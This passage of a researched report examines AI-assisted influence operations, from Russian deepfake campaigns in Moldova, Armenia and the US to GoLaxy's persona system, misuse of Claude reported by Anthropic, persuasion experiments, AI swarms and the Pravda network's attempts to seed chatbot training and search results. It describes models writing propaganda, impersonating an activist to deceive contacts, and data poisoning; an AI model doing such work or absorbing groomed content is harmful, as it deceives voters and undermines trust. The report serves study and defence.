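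The researchers attribute the rise to free consumer AI tools. Part of the rise could have other causes, such as a bigger staff or the researchers knowing better where to look by their third report. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367, but videos made up a little under two-thirds of the items in both periods, so the other formats must have grown about as fast.

Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person to turn any text into speech in that person's voice. In February 2025 the operators posted a video in which Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. The footage came from a real video on the university's YouTube channel, in which she was talking about a research prize.

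*Stolen voices* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined 135 items from the first three months of 2025. About 40 per cent of the videos combined real footage with an AI-generated voice. The operators impersonated academics about four times as often as people in any other profession, probably because professors sound authoritative and few viewers know their real voices.

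Yet the operators soon cut back on impersonating individuals. According to ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), the share of posts that did so fell by 30 percentage points in the next quarter, to 7 per cent. The share that impersonated news organisations rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the share in English rose from 69 to 96 per cent. ISD thinks the operators wanted to produce content faster. If so, cloning voices and working in other languages still took more effort than copying a logo and writing a script in English, even with AI.

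### Why the operators write to fact-checkers

By June 2024, according to Nordot, the operators had targeted more than 800 news organisations with around 2,400 tweets and over 200 emails. The 2025 report gives a far larger figure of up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 media and fact-checking recipients since September 2024. This looks like a calculated maximum. CheckFirst says it recorded over 700 emails, and 700 times 240 is 168,000, so the estimate seems to assume that every recipient got every message, or two or three a day.

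The operators benefit if a fact-checker responds to their claim. A debunk repeats the claim to the fact-checker's readers, who may far outnumber the people who saw the original. Checking also takes time that a newsroom could have spent on a more damaging story. And press coverage gives the operators something to show their superiors, as newspaper cuttings once did for the KGB.

It is less clear that debunks make anyone believe the claims. Most people who read that a video is fake presumably become less inclined to believe it, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for this campaign. But if the operators aim to spread general distrust, they could still gain from having their fakes exposed.

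The emails also waste less of fact-checkers' time than they did at first. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, a Croatian fact-checker recalls taking the first few for genuine inquiries. Fact-checkers then warned one another, and most now recognise the emails and ignore them. The messages were easy to spot because they repeated the same excited words and were written in English even when sent to Serbia. A language model could have fixed both problems, but the researchers found that the operators had not used AI to write the emails.

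ISD now recommends writing about the operation only when a fake gains a real audience or the tactics change. CheckFirst advises journalists who do cover a fake to explain the campaign behind it.

### Views and removals

The platforms responded very differently, and X changed its approach during 2025. The removal rates below come from ISD's samples, and the other figures for Bluesky and TikTok come from both research teams.

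| Platform | What it did | What the posts achieved |
|---|---|---|
| X | Removed about 20 per cent of sampled posts from January to March 2025, and 73 per cent from April to June | One video passed 4.2 million views, and the others attracted little except bots |
| Bluesky | Suspended 65 per cent of the fake accounts that CheckFirst and Reset Tech found, and removed over 90 per cent of ISD's sample from April to June | Less than one like per post on average |
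| TikTok | Removed over 90 per cent of ISD's sample from April to June | 13 accounts collected 3 million views before TikTok demoted them |

CheckFirst and Reset Tech complained that X had taken minimal action. Judging by ISD's figures, the complaint was fair for the first part of the year but out of date by the summer.

The TikTok total is hard to interpret because some of the accounts that ISD examined had more likes than views, in one case nearly ten times as many, which real viewers could not have produced. On X, all the reposts of an item often came within one minute. Such engagement is cheap to buy. In tests on seven platforms by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 likes, views and other interactions.

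The video with 4.2 million views falsely claimed that USAID, the American aid agency, had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. It was the only one of the 135 items to reach a large real audience, and it did so because accounts outside the operation shared it, first a well-known conspiracy account and then other prominent ones.

### Moldova, September 2025

Moldova, a small former Soviet republic between Romania and Ukraine, elected a new parliament on 28 September 2025. President Maia Sandu's party wants the country to join the European Union. Overload's operators barely mentioned Moldova from January to March, but it was the subject of more than a quarter of the posts that ISD collected from April to June. The operators used the logos of Euronews, Deutsche Welle and others in posts that portrayed Sandu as corrupt and unpopular.

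ISD found little genuine engagement with these posts, but its sample ended three months before the vote, and the campaign apparently kept growing. *Pro-Kremlin actors launch large scale disinformation campaign targeting Armenia's elections* (Schumann and Paternoster, 2026) reports that analysts ranked the Moldovan campaign above the later one in Armenia, which had produced 343 fake videos by early May 2026. ISD's spring findings may therefore understate how many Moldovans saw the fakes in September.

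ISD attributed accounts to Overload based on signs such as their creation dates, AI voice-overs, stolen logos and contact with known bot networks. These signs are good evidence that the same people run a set of accounts, but weaker evidence of who employs them. Several organisations, including Microsoft, consider the operation aligned with the Russian government. Its place in Russia's wider propaganda apparatus is also uncertain. The Record's *Armenia’s pro-Europe party wins election despite Russia-linked disinformation* describes Overload as part of Doppelganger, while Recorded Future (2024) says only that the two probably share some organisation or methods.

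A separate case was more directly connected to Russia. Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Anthropic disabled accounts that had used its Claude model to create articles and distribute them to Russian state media. Some of this work amplified invented claims about Sandu before the election.

Fake videos have been only a small part of Russia's efforts in Moldova. According to ISD, Russian operations there have mostly been offline and have included vote buying, organised transport to the polls, fraudulent voting and voter intimidation. A bribe works directly on the last of the five steps, because the voter does not have to see or believe any message. In 2025 the Moldovan authorities also accused Russia of cyberattacks and hoax bomb threats.

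Sandu's party won just over 50 per cent of the vote and kept its majority.

### Armenia, June 2026

Armenia is formally a Russian ally, but Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan has moved it towards the EU since Russia failed to stop Azerbaijan from retaking the region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Before the parliamentary election of 7 June 2026, fake news reports claimed that his re-election would bring war with Russia. More than a dozen videos alleged a secret deal in which France would support Pashinyan in the election and Armenia would then attack Russia. The fact-checking company NewsGuard counted 31 fake reports about him in one week in May, according to the Taipei Times' *Russian disinformation targets Armenian election* (2026).

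Antibot4Navalny, a collective that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the videos to Matryoshka. Storm-1516, the network behind DCWeekly, ran its own campaign at the same time. According to *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation*, Storm-1516 targeted Armenia more often than any other country in the year to April 2026. RANE (2026) reports that the Swedish outlet Blankspot obtained a leaked Russian programme of "anti-Pashinyan" work for 2026. The programme called for turning the election into a vote of confidence in Pashinyan himself and for recruiting more pro-Russian opinion makers.

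Some of the posts on X had tens of thousands of views, but researchers told Schumann and Paternoster that the counts were inflated. If each video had the same chance of success as Overload's 135 items in early 2025, the 343 videos should have produced two or three hits on the scale of the USAID video, but Schumann and Paternoster describe none. The audience in Armenia is much smaller than X's English-speaking audience, which may explain part of the difference.

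DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) provides the best evidence on reach and covers the spread of pro-Russian material generally, not only the fake videos. DFRLab compared nine pro-Russian Armenian news sites with nine mainstream ones from January to early June in 2025 and 2026. It used software to find near-identical text, even in translation, and counted how often each site cited Russian sources.

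| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on pro-Russian sites | | Up about 16 per cent |
| Russian sources cited by pro-Russian sites, per 1,000 articles | About 64 | About 78 |
| Russian sources cited by mainstream sites, per 1,000 articles | 44 | 23 |
| Mentions of ten pro-Russian Telegram channels in 100 popular ones | 767 | 1,118 |

The pro-Russian sites published more, and the mainstream press used less material from Russia. Telegram appears to be a limited exception, because five channels accounted for the vast majority of the mentions there across the two periods, and the channels that repeated the material most were friendly to Russia.

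A fall in mainstream citations does not prove that the campaign failed. The Armenian and Russian governments fell out during this period, and Armenian editors might have turned away from Russian agencies whatever the propagandists did. Russian outlets can also reach Armenians directly. In a 2024 survey, 47 per cent of respondents said they used Russian television as a news source. DFRLab acknowledges that mainstream sites could have promoted similar ideas without copying text that its software could trace.

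The study also found AI use in the comments under Telegram posts. Between December and June, 104 bots left 13,226 comments in 111 channels. Nearly every comment was unique, showed signs of AI generation, and matched the language of the post, so one account might write Armenian in one channel and Russian in another. At the quota the former Russian troll described, one person could have typed them all in 98 shifts. AI probably contributed less by adding volume than by producing fluent Armenian and replies that fitted each post.

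The bots wrote less than 2 per cent of the comments in DFRLab's sample. Readers left 14,617 reactions on the bots' comments, or about one per comment, and more than a third were negative, such as clown faces and thumbs down. Positive reactions clustered in channels that already took the same position, so DFRLab concludes that the bots reinforced existing views more than they changed them.

Again, there were other methods besides AI. At least nine of the pro-Russian websites posed as independent but appear to have had a common operator. Five of them sent their advertising income to the same Google account, and nine had registered with a Russian web-traffic service so close together that someone had probably set them up as a batch. This is strong evidence of a hidden network, but it does not show who in Russia, if anyone, directed it. DFRLab's *From Chisinau to Yerevan* (2026) describes how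 Evrazia, a Russian organisation under American, EU and British sanctions, brought its Moldovan methods to Armenia. Polskie Radio's *Armenia election campaign hit by Russian disinformation, online influence schemes, analysts say* (2026) also mentions paid influence operations. On polling day, hoaxers sent bomb threats to several polling stations.

Others besides the Russians were making fakes. Newswav's *Fake Pride, masked men and a surge in misinformation* reports that Armenian fact-checkers linked an anonymous group with almost 100,000 Facebook followers to one of Pashinyan's top aides. The head of the fact-checking team said that "everyone" was spreading AI-generated fake videos.

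Pashinyan's party won 49.8 per cent of the vote, and the main pro-Russian party about 23 per cent. Matryoshka continued after the election with stories based on invented leaks.

### The United States, November 2026

In September 2026 Matryoshka turned to the American midterm elections. *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (The Insider, 2026) uses details from Antibot4Navalny to describe 16 videos in which celebrities appeared to call Democrats criminals and paedophiles and urge people not to vote for them. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators took real footage of actors such as Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd, altered the sound and added CNN's logo. This is the Bourdon method applied to celebrities. They attract more attention than a Montpellier lecturer, but their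 voices and politics are well known, which can make a fake easier to recognise, and their publicists can deny it.

Other videos made false or unsupported claims about Democratic Senate candidates in at least nine states, including Georgia, Ohio and Texas. The threat-analysis company Graphika attributed these videos to Overload. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, says US intelligence had concluded in classified assessments that the Kremlin authorised a new online campaign. Officials thought it less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

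In October two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, told *Politico* that Russia was behind an online campaign to discredit candidates. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), they were relying on a classified report that described Moscow using AI to undermine trust in candidates and the elections. Outsiders can't check that report, and the two men belong to the party that the videos attacked. But Antibot4Navalny and Graphika had reached similar conclusions from the posts, and the *Times* had reported the intelligence agencies' view a month earlier.

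The celebrity videos recorded many more views than the operation's previous American work, but Bloomberg described "an army of bots" inflating the numbers (quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) found that none of a set of videos alleging election fraud had reached 7,000 views. In 2026 a clip could reach 200,000 within an hour, but Bloomberg found that the count then stopped completely and that the posts had almost no likes or reposts. When real people are watching a video, its views grow unevenly and taper off, and some viewers respond to it.

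The operators may have hoped that X's software or users would treat the clips as popular. The numbers could equally have been meant for whoever was paying. Either way, the increase from 7,000 views to 200,000 is not evidence that AI helped the operation find viewers.

Storm-1516 may have reached more people with fewer videos. On 20 October, clips appeared on X that baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. One post had more than 1.3 million views. Researchers at Graphika, the security company Alethea and Clemson University attributed the clips to Storm-1516, which tends to rely on influencers with real followers. Nobody has published how many of those views came from people, or how many came from Texans.

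People familiar with American intelligence told Drozdiak that China had focused on races that mattered for policy towards Beijing, and that Iran had tried to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. The Trump administration had closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and a similar centre under the director of national intelligence, so the public depended more on private researchers and leaks.

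The Democrats won the midterms. All the assessments described here predate the vote, so none could test whether the videos changed it.

### What the results can show

The side that Russia opposed won all three elections, so if the campaigns aimed to change who governs, they failed. They could still have changed many votes.

In Armenia, the winning party finished about 27 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. To close that gap, the video campaign would have had to persuade more than 13 per cent of all voters to switch from the winner to the runner-up. The result shows that it didn't persuade that many, but it could still have persuaded 2 per cent. That would be a remarkable success for a few hundred videos, and enough to decide a closer election.

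The change since the previous election is no better a measure of the campaign's effect. Pashinyan's party had won about 54 per cent in 2021, so it lost some four points, and RUSI's *Armenia’s Election* describes the Kremlin as focused on his weakened mandate. Propaganda might have caused some of that drop, but so might five more years in office and the loss of Nagorno-Karabakh. The campaign may also have helped the party, since turnout was the highest since 2018 and some people may have voted because they resented Russian interference.

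A victory would have been equally ambiguous evidence of the propaganda's effect. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Overload's operators spread fake warnings of terrorist attacks and a post claiming that voting was "not worth dying for" unless it was for the AfD. The AfD doubled its share of the vote and passed the Social Design Agency's target. But the party was already polling at around 20 per cent before Overload's operators turned to the election in late January, and the only item in ISD's sample with a large real audience was about USAID, not the election.

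Comparing election results across countries does not show whether the campaigns work, because Russia chooses its targets. If it puts most effort into countries where a pro-Western government is likely to win, the side it backs will usually lose even if the campaigns help. If it concentrates on close races, its side will win some of them by luck. The fake videos also coincide with other things that could affect the vote. If Sandu's party had lost, nobody could have separated the effect of a fake Euronews report from that of vote-buying, and in Armenia the government was arresting people connected with the pro-Russian opposition while the videos circulated.

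To test the fakes' effect properly, researchers would need to know who saw them and how those people's views changed. They could survey the same voters before and after a campaign, as Eady and colleagues did in 2016, and match the answers to what appeared in each person's feed. The surveys should ask about turnout and trust in elections as well as party choice. They could also ask whether people had heard a particular story, such as the one about the secret deal with France, and include an invented story that no one had spread, because some people will claim to have heard any story they are asked about.

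Such a study would have to be large. Suppose researchers compare the vote of people who saw the fakes with that of otherwise similar people who did not, in an election where about half of voters support the targeted party. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

people. For a difference of five percentage points that is about 1,600 in each group, and for one point it is about 39,000. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote reduces these numbers a great deal, because most never change their minds.

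Even a large survey would not make the two groups alike, since people who follow conspiracy accounts differ from those who don't. Platforms remove some fakes within minutes and others after days, partly by chance, so researchers could reduce this problem by comparing users who would have seen a video with similar users who logged in just after its removal. Only the platforms have the records needed, and the same records would show how many of the 1.3 million views of the Talarico post came from real people.

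## Automated fake personas: GoLaxy and services for hire

Unlike a fake video, which is the same for every viewer, a persona run by a language model can reply to each person, draw on what that person said last week and continue for as long as they do. The 2023 forecast from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown predicted this kind of one-to-one propaganda. In August 2025, two American researchers wrote that a Chinese company called GoLaxy was already doing something close to it.

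### The GoLaxy documents

A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a GoLaxy employee unhappy about pay and conditions apparently leaked a collection of PDFs in Mandarin. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (not the Goldstein who tested GPT-3's propaganda) received a link to them from a colleague. He and the political scientist Brett Benson described the documents in a newspaper essay, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) then released nearly 400 pages that September.

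The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which starts by collecting data on people. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The system is then supposed to produce content for its targets and spread it through humanlike fake accounts. Thomson, in The Register, quotes GoLaxy's claim that it "already possesses the ability" to follow political events, choose targets in real time and mount rapid counterattacks.

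In their essay, carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Benson and Goldstein wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the profiles. According to Defense One, the researchers believe GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and had worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The American profiles show only that GoLaxy gathered information, and a lobbying firm might keep similar files. The headline figures are counts of people profiled and don't measure how many people GoLaxy reached.

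GoLaxy denied building a bot network, doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, or specially collecting data on American officials, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The last denial could still allow for collecting politicians' public posts, because GoLaxy also said that its products rely mainly on open-source data. After the newspaper contacted it, GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from its website. The removals make its denials harder to believe, but they don't show which parts of GoPro ever worked.

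The documents are also poor evidence of what GoLaxy could do by 2025. Most have no date, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The system may have improved a great deal since then, or it may never have worked as described.

GoLaxy was also trying to win customers. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad, discusses the company. By 2026, Benson and Goldstein, in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, described GoLaxy as a firm that "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military, which is sensible caution about a vendor's account of its own clients.

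### A service that chose when to comment

A case that Anthropic found on its own servers provides better evidence of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator with more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona that had its own political leanings. When a real person posted something, the operator used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, based on what the client wanted. Claude also wrote the replies in suitable languages, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the results.

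The clients were in several countries outside the United States and had different aims. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that any state was involved.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. The account figure seems to count the accounts that the personas approached, including those whose owners never noticed a "like". If there were 20,000 such accounts, each persona engaged with about 200 on average. Anthropic doesn't report how many people replied or changed their minds.

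The operator wanted the personas to engage steadily over a long period and promote moderate positions, and apparently wasn't trying to go viral, so the lack of a viral post doesn't mean the service failed. To judge the service, a client would need to know whether people had come to trust the personas, and even the operator may not have known that.

### Persona networks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine more influence operations that used Claude. Four of them relied heavily on fake people.

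| Operation | Fake accounts | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented local news sites in about 20 languages | About 70 for the sites, and more than 250 to comment | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | Two |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three |
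| Messages to Iranians | Not stated | People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group | Two |

The largest network, the Malaysian platform, did not reach the highest category. It held millions of voter records and sorted its targets by constituency, but Anthropic found no sign that its material had spread among real communities. Its dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official's account. The operators could also set the number of artificial views an account received, and once requested a million for the prime minister. With 1,000 accounts, that would be 1,000 views each. A client using such a dashboard would see the service's own activity counted as success.

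LKM seems to have sold its services to anyone who paid. It rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response. Hiring such a firm helps a government hide its involvement, but its rivals can hire the same firms, so buying personas gives it no lasting advantage over them.

The operator in the Emirati case was partly targeting a few officials. The operator wrote human-rights testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. Anthropic says in its overview that such testimony was delivered, but says in its account of the case that it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its audience.

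Only the Iranian operation clearly held private conversations. Its members gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it to write as that person. Claude then discussed politics with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know AI was involved. The group also used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. This is close to what the GoLaxy documents advertise, though the group belonged to an exiled opposition movement, not a state.

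Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases attracted little or no genuine engagement, though it stopped some of the operations before they could build a following. The operations with the largest real audiences put Claude's text on established radio stations and other state media.

### How far a conversation moves people

AI conversation looks much more effective in experiments. The largest set is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

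The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference.

| Change | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
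| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Personalisation included telling the model what the participant thought and why, and training models on details such as age and party. No version added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These findings weaken the case for buying psychological profiles to make arguments more persuasive. The profiles could still help an operator decide whom to approach, which neither study tested.

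Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British experiments were far larger and found a substantial one. The second row of the table may be the most useful result for operators. Selecting replies in this way raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need a hosted model to hold a persuasive conversation. Hiring skilled people would not help much either, since models are now more persuasive than they are in writing, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

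The models were most persuasive, but less accurate, when they made many factual claims. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system combining every advantage would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points and that almost 30 per cent of its claims would be false.

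When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly than the reason people were persuaded. Paul and Matthews cited evidence that the number of arguments can sway people who care little about a subject, and the number of claims may have the same effect within a single conversation.

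*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in real elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. The effects had weakened but not disappeared a month later.

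Fewer people changed their vote. Talking to the Harris chatbot raised the share who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and talking to the Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4. The gains were larger in Canada in 2025, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points when the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, leaving out personalisation made no significant difference to how people said they would vote.

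### Strangers and friends

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk. Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in Lin's study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this might have made them more resistant than the targets of a hidden persona. But a persona first has to get a reply from someone who has no reason to give one.

The British participants did show some interest. They averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes, though they could have stopped after two and still been paid. But they had already set time aside for a survey, and the researchers doubt that people would keep up such demanding discussions elsewhere. The eight-week chatbot study by Velez and colleagues supports that doubt, since the effect there was less than a tenth of the effect of an assigned conversation.

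In the earlier example of an election with 5 million voters, about 12,500 people would have to switch sides. If 2 per cent of conversations produce a switch, roughly the American result, the operator needs 625,000 full conversations. At Poilievre's 7.2 per cent, it needs about 174,000. If one stranger in 100 is willing to talk for that long, the operator would have to approach 62 million people in the first case and 17 million in the second, both far more than the number of voters. The conversations would also have to take place just before the vote, because more than half of the effect would probably fade within a month.

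The one-in-100 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have published a real one. At a higher rate of one in ten, the Canadian result would require 1.7 million approaches, which is still a third of the electorate but no longer impossible.

Impersonating someone the targets already know avoids most of this difficulty. The Iranian activist's contacts had a reason to answer, and perhaps to believe what they read. But this method only works on people who know the real person, and one phone call could expose the fake. The group sent an invented news headline to just over 30 contacts at once, a tiny audience compared with those of the other campaigns described here.

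Conversation is also worthwhile when one person matters enough. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an operator working in Chinese who tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur military units, and offered to pay them. A single recruit could have justified the effort. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. This was espionage rather than propaganda, and Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. But the case shows the labor AI saves, since the operator would otherwise have needed an Arabic speaker for every conversation.

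### Can agents manufacture a consensus?

Personas could influence people without talking to them directly, by making an opinion look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026, that AI will make this much more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

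They start from the claim that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. When many apparently unconnected people agree, their agreement looks informative because each seems to have reached the conclusion separately. A swarm can create the appearance of such agreement without any separate judgements behind it. Real people may then repeat the opinion, and others will take them as further independent voices.

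Suppose 90 people in a town are arguing online about closing a hospital, with 45 on each side. Ten personas joining one side turn an even split into a 55–45 majority. In a national argument among 900,000 people, the same shift takes 100,000 personas. If this reasoning is right, swarms should be most dangerous in small communities, where they would also be hardest for outside researchers to notice. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the idea to Africa, where several of Anthropic's cases took place.

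Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their article is an argument rather than an experiment. In the nearest experimental evidence, from Dash and colleagues, people who saw many AI paraphrases of one claim thought that slightly more of the public agreed with it, but did not significantly change their own beliefs. This supports the article's argument about perceived agreement, but not its argument about belief. However, participants saw the paraphrases in a single sitting and from no one they knew, whereas a swarm would have months to become familiar to its targets.

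The article also uses the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as an example of the limits of human operators that AI could help overcome. The example is only partly convincing. Agents that learned from people's reactions might have found undecided voters instead of strong Republicans. But most of the agency's accounts had hardly any audience, and posting faster would not have given them one.

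Accounts are fairly easy to get. In its sixth annual test, NATO StratCom COE found that fake engagement was still widely on sale despite the EU's new laws on digital platforms, although its test posts were not political. Keeping accounts is harder, and Chinese operators lost almost 200 in a few days. Operators also lose more when a platform removes a persona that needs months to gain people's trust than when it removes a disposable spam account.

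Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade detectors that flag accounts behaving alike, because each agent can write and post differently. They describe detection as an arms race in which defenders can make attacks harder but cannot stop them all. They also warn that a detector may wrongly flag a genuine grassroots movement as a swarm. So far, the commercial services have been much less subtle. LKM's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and most of its commenting accounts were created in the same two months.

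Limited attention could also work against swarms. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that when AI-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking software may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which new personas lack. A successful flood of fake citizens could therefore make these personas less useful and increase the value of influencers such as those who spread the Zelensky yacht story.

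None of the operations Anthropic describes clearly meets the definition of a swarm. The Iranian group came closest, with agents that shared a platform and kept long-term memory files, but a committee still approved the content and editors corrected it. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test of how much of this work an AI could do alone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, one of its models, two simulated campaigns with 70 success criteria each. The model refused almost everything until it was tested without its safety training. It then did better than earlier models but needed substantial human direction for most steps, and it could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. Anthropic has built stronger models since then, so these limits may already be out of date.

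## The Pravda network and the attempt to influence chatbots' answers

People bring their questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, while a fake persona has to find strangers willing to talk to it. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) reports that about half of Americans use these chatbots. A propagandist who could change the chatbots' answers would reach those people without followers or an influencer's help.

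LLM grooming means publishing pages to influence what chatbots learn, retrieve or cite. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term in its work on the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites.

### How a page gets into an answer

A page can influence a chatbot through the model's training data or through a web search.

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, when they collect training text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from the Pravda network in the archive, and signs that some models had absorbed them. But developers filter the archive before they train on it, and the propaganda is a small part of what remains. If a crawl of 2.5 billion pages contained 5 million of the network's articles, they would make up one page in 500, and many would be translations of one another.

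The World Economic Forum warns that such attacks need little to succeed, citing a study in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a model. That result doesn't transfer easily to propaganda. A hidden vulnerability typically makes a model react to a rare phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicts the planted documents. A claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with everything else people have written about the war.

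Propagandists can influence a chatbot's answers more quickly through web searches than through its training data. A new page can appear in an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it, and it only has to be among the best matches for one question. Miller (2026) points out in *AI Manipulation* that this works without changing the model. It is also easier to stop, because a company can exclude a website from its searches but can't easily remove a page's influence from a trained model.

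Researchers have to turn off web search to study the effect of training alone. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian test that did this. Models answered neutral, slanted and malicious questions in English, Estonian and Russian, and another model graded their answers. Versions of Anthropic's Claude took six of the top ten places. A model could score poorly because it was trained on Pravda pages or on ordinary Russian newspapers, so the ranking can't show whether grooming had any effect.

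### The network

VIGINUM, the French government's disinformation watchdog, exposed the Pravda network in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, a Crimea-based IT company that the EU sanctioned in 2025. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the network has more than 150 websites and translates its material into more than 80 languages. The network does hardly any reporting of its own, instead using software to copy, translate and publish articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram. Its biggest sources in March 2026 were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and RT.

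The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). That is about 9,800 a day, or 66 a day per site. By 8 August 2025 the total had reached 5,089,708, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*.

People can also come across the network's material through other websites. ISD's *Link by link* found 919 outside sites that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and suggests that the network's volume helped because writers looking for sources kept finding its articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links in Wikipedia articles, most of them to the network's earliest site. Search engines commonly treat links from other sites as a sign that a page is worth showing, so these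 links could help the network reach chatbots as well as people.

A story from February 2026 shows how the copying works. A Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment published an article claiming that President Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call. On 3 February, 20 Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels carried the claim, in languages from Greek to Portuguese. Anyone who then searched for the call would have found many pages, all based on one article.

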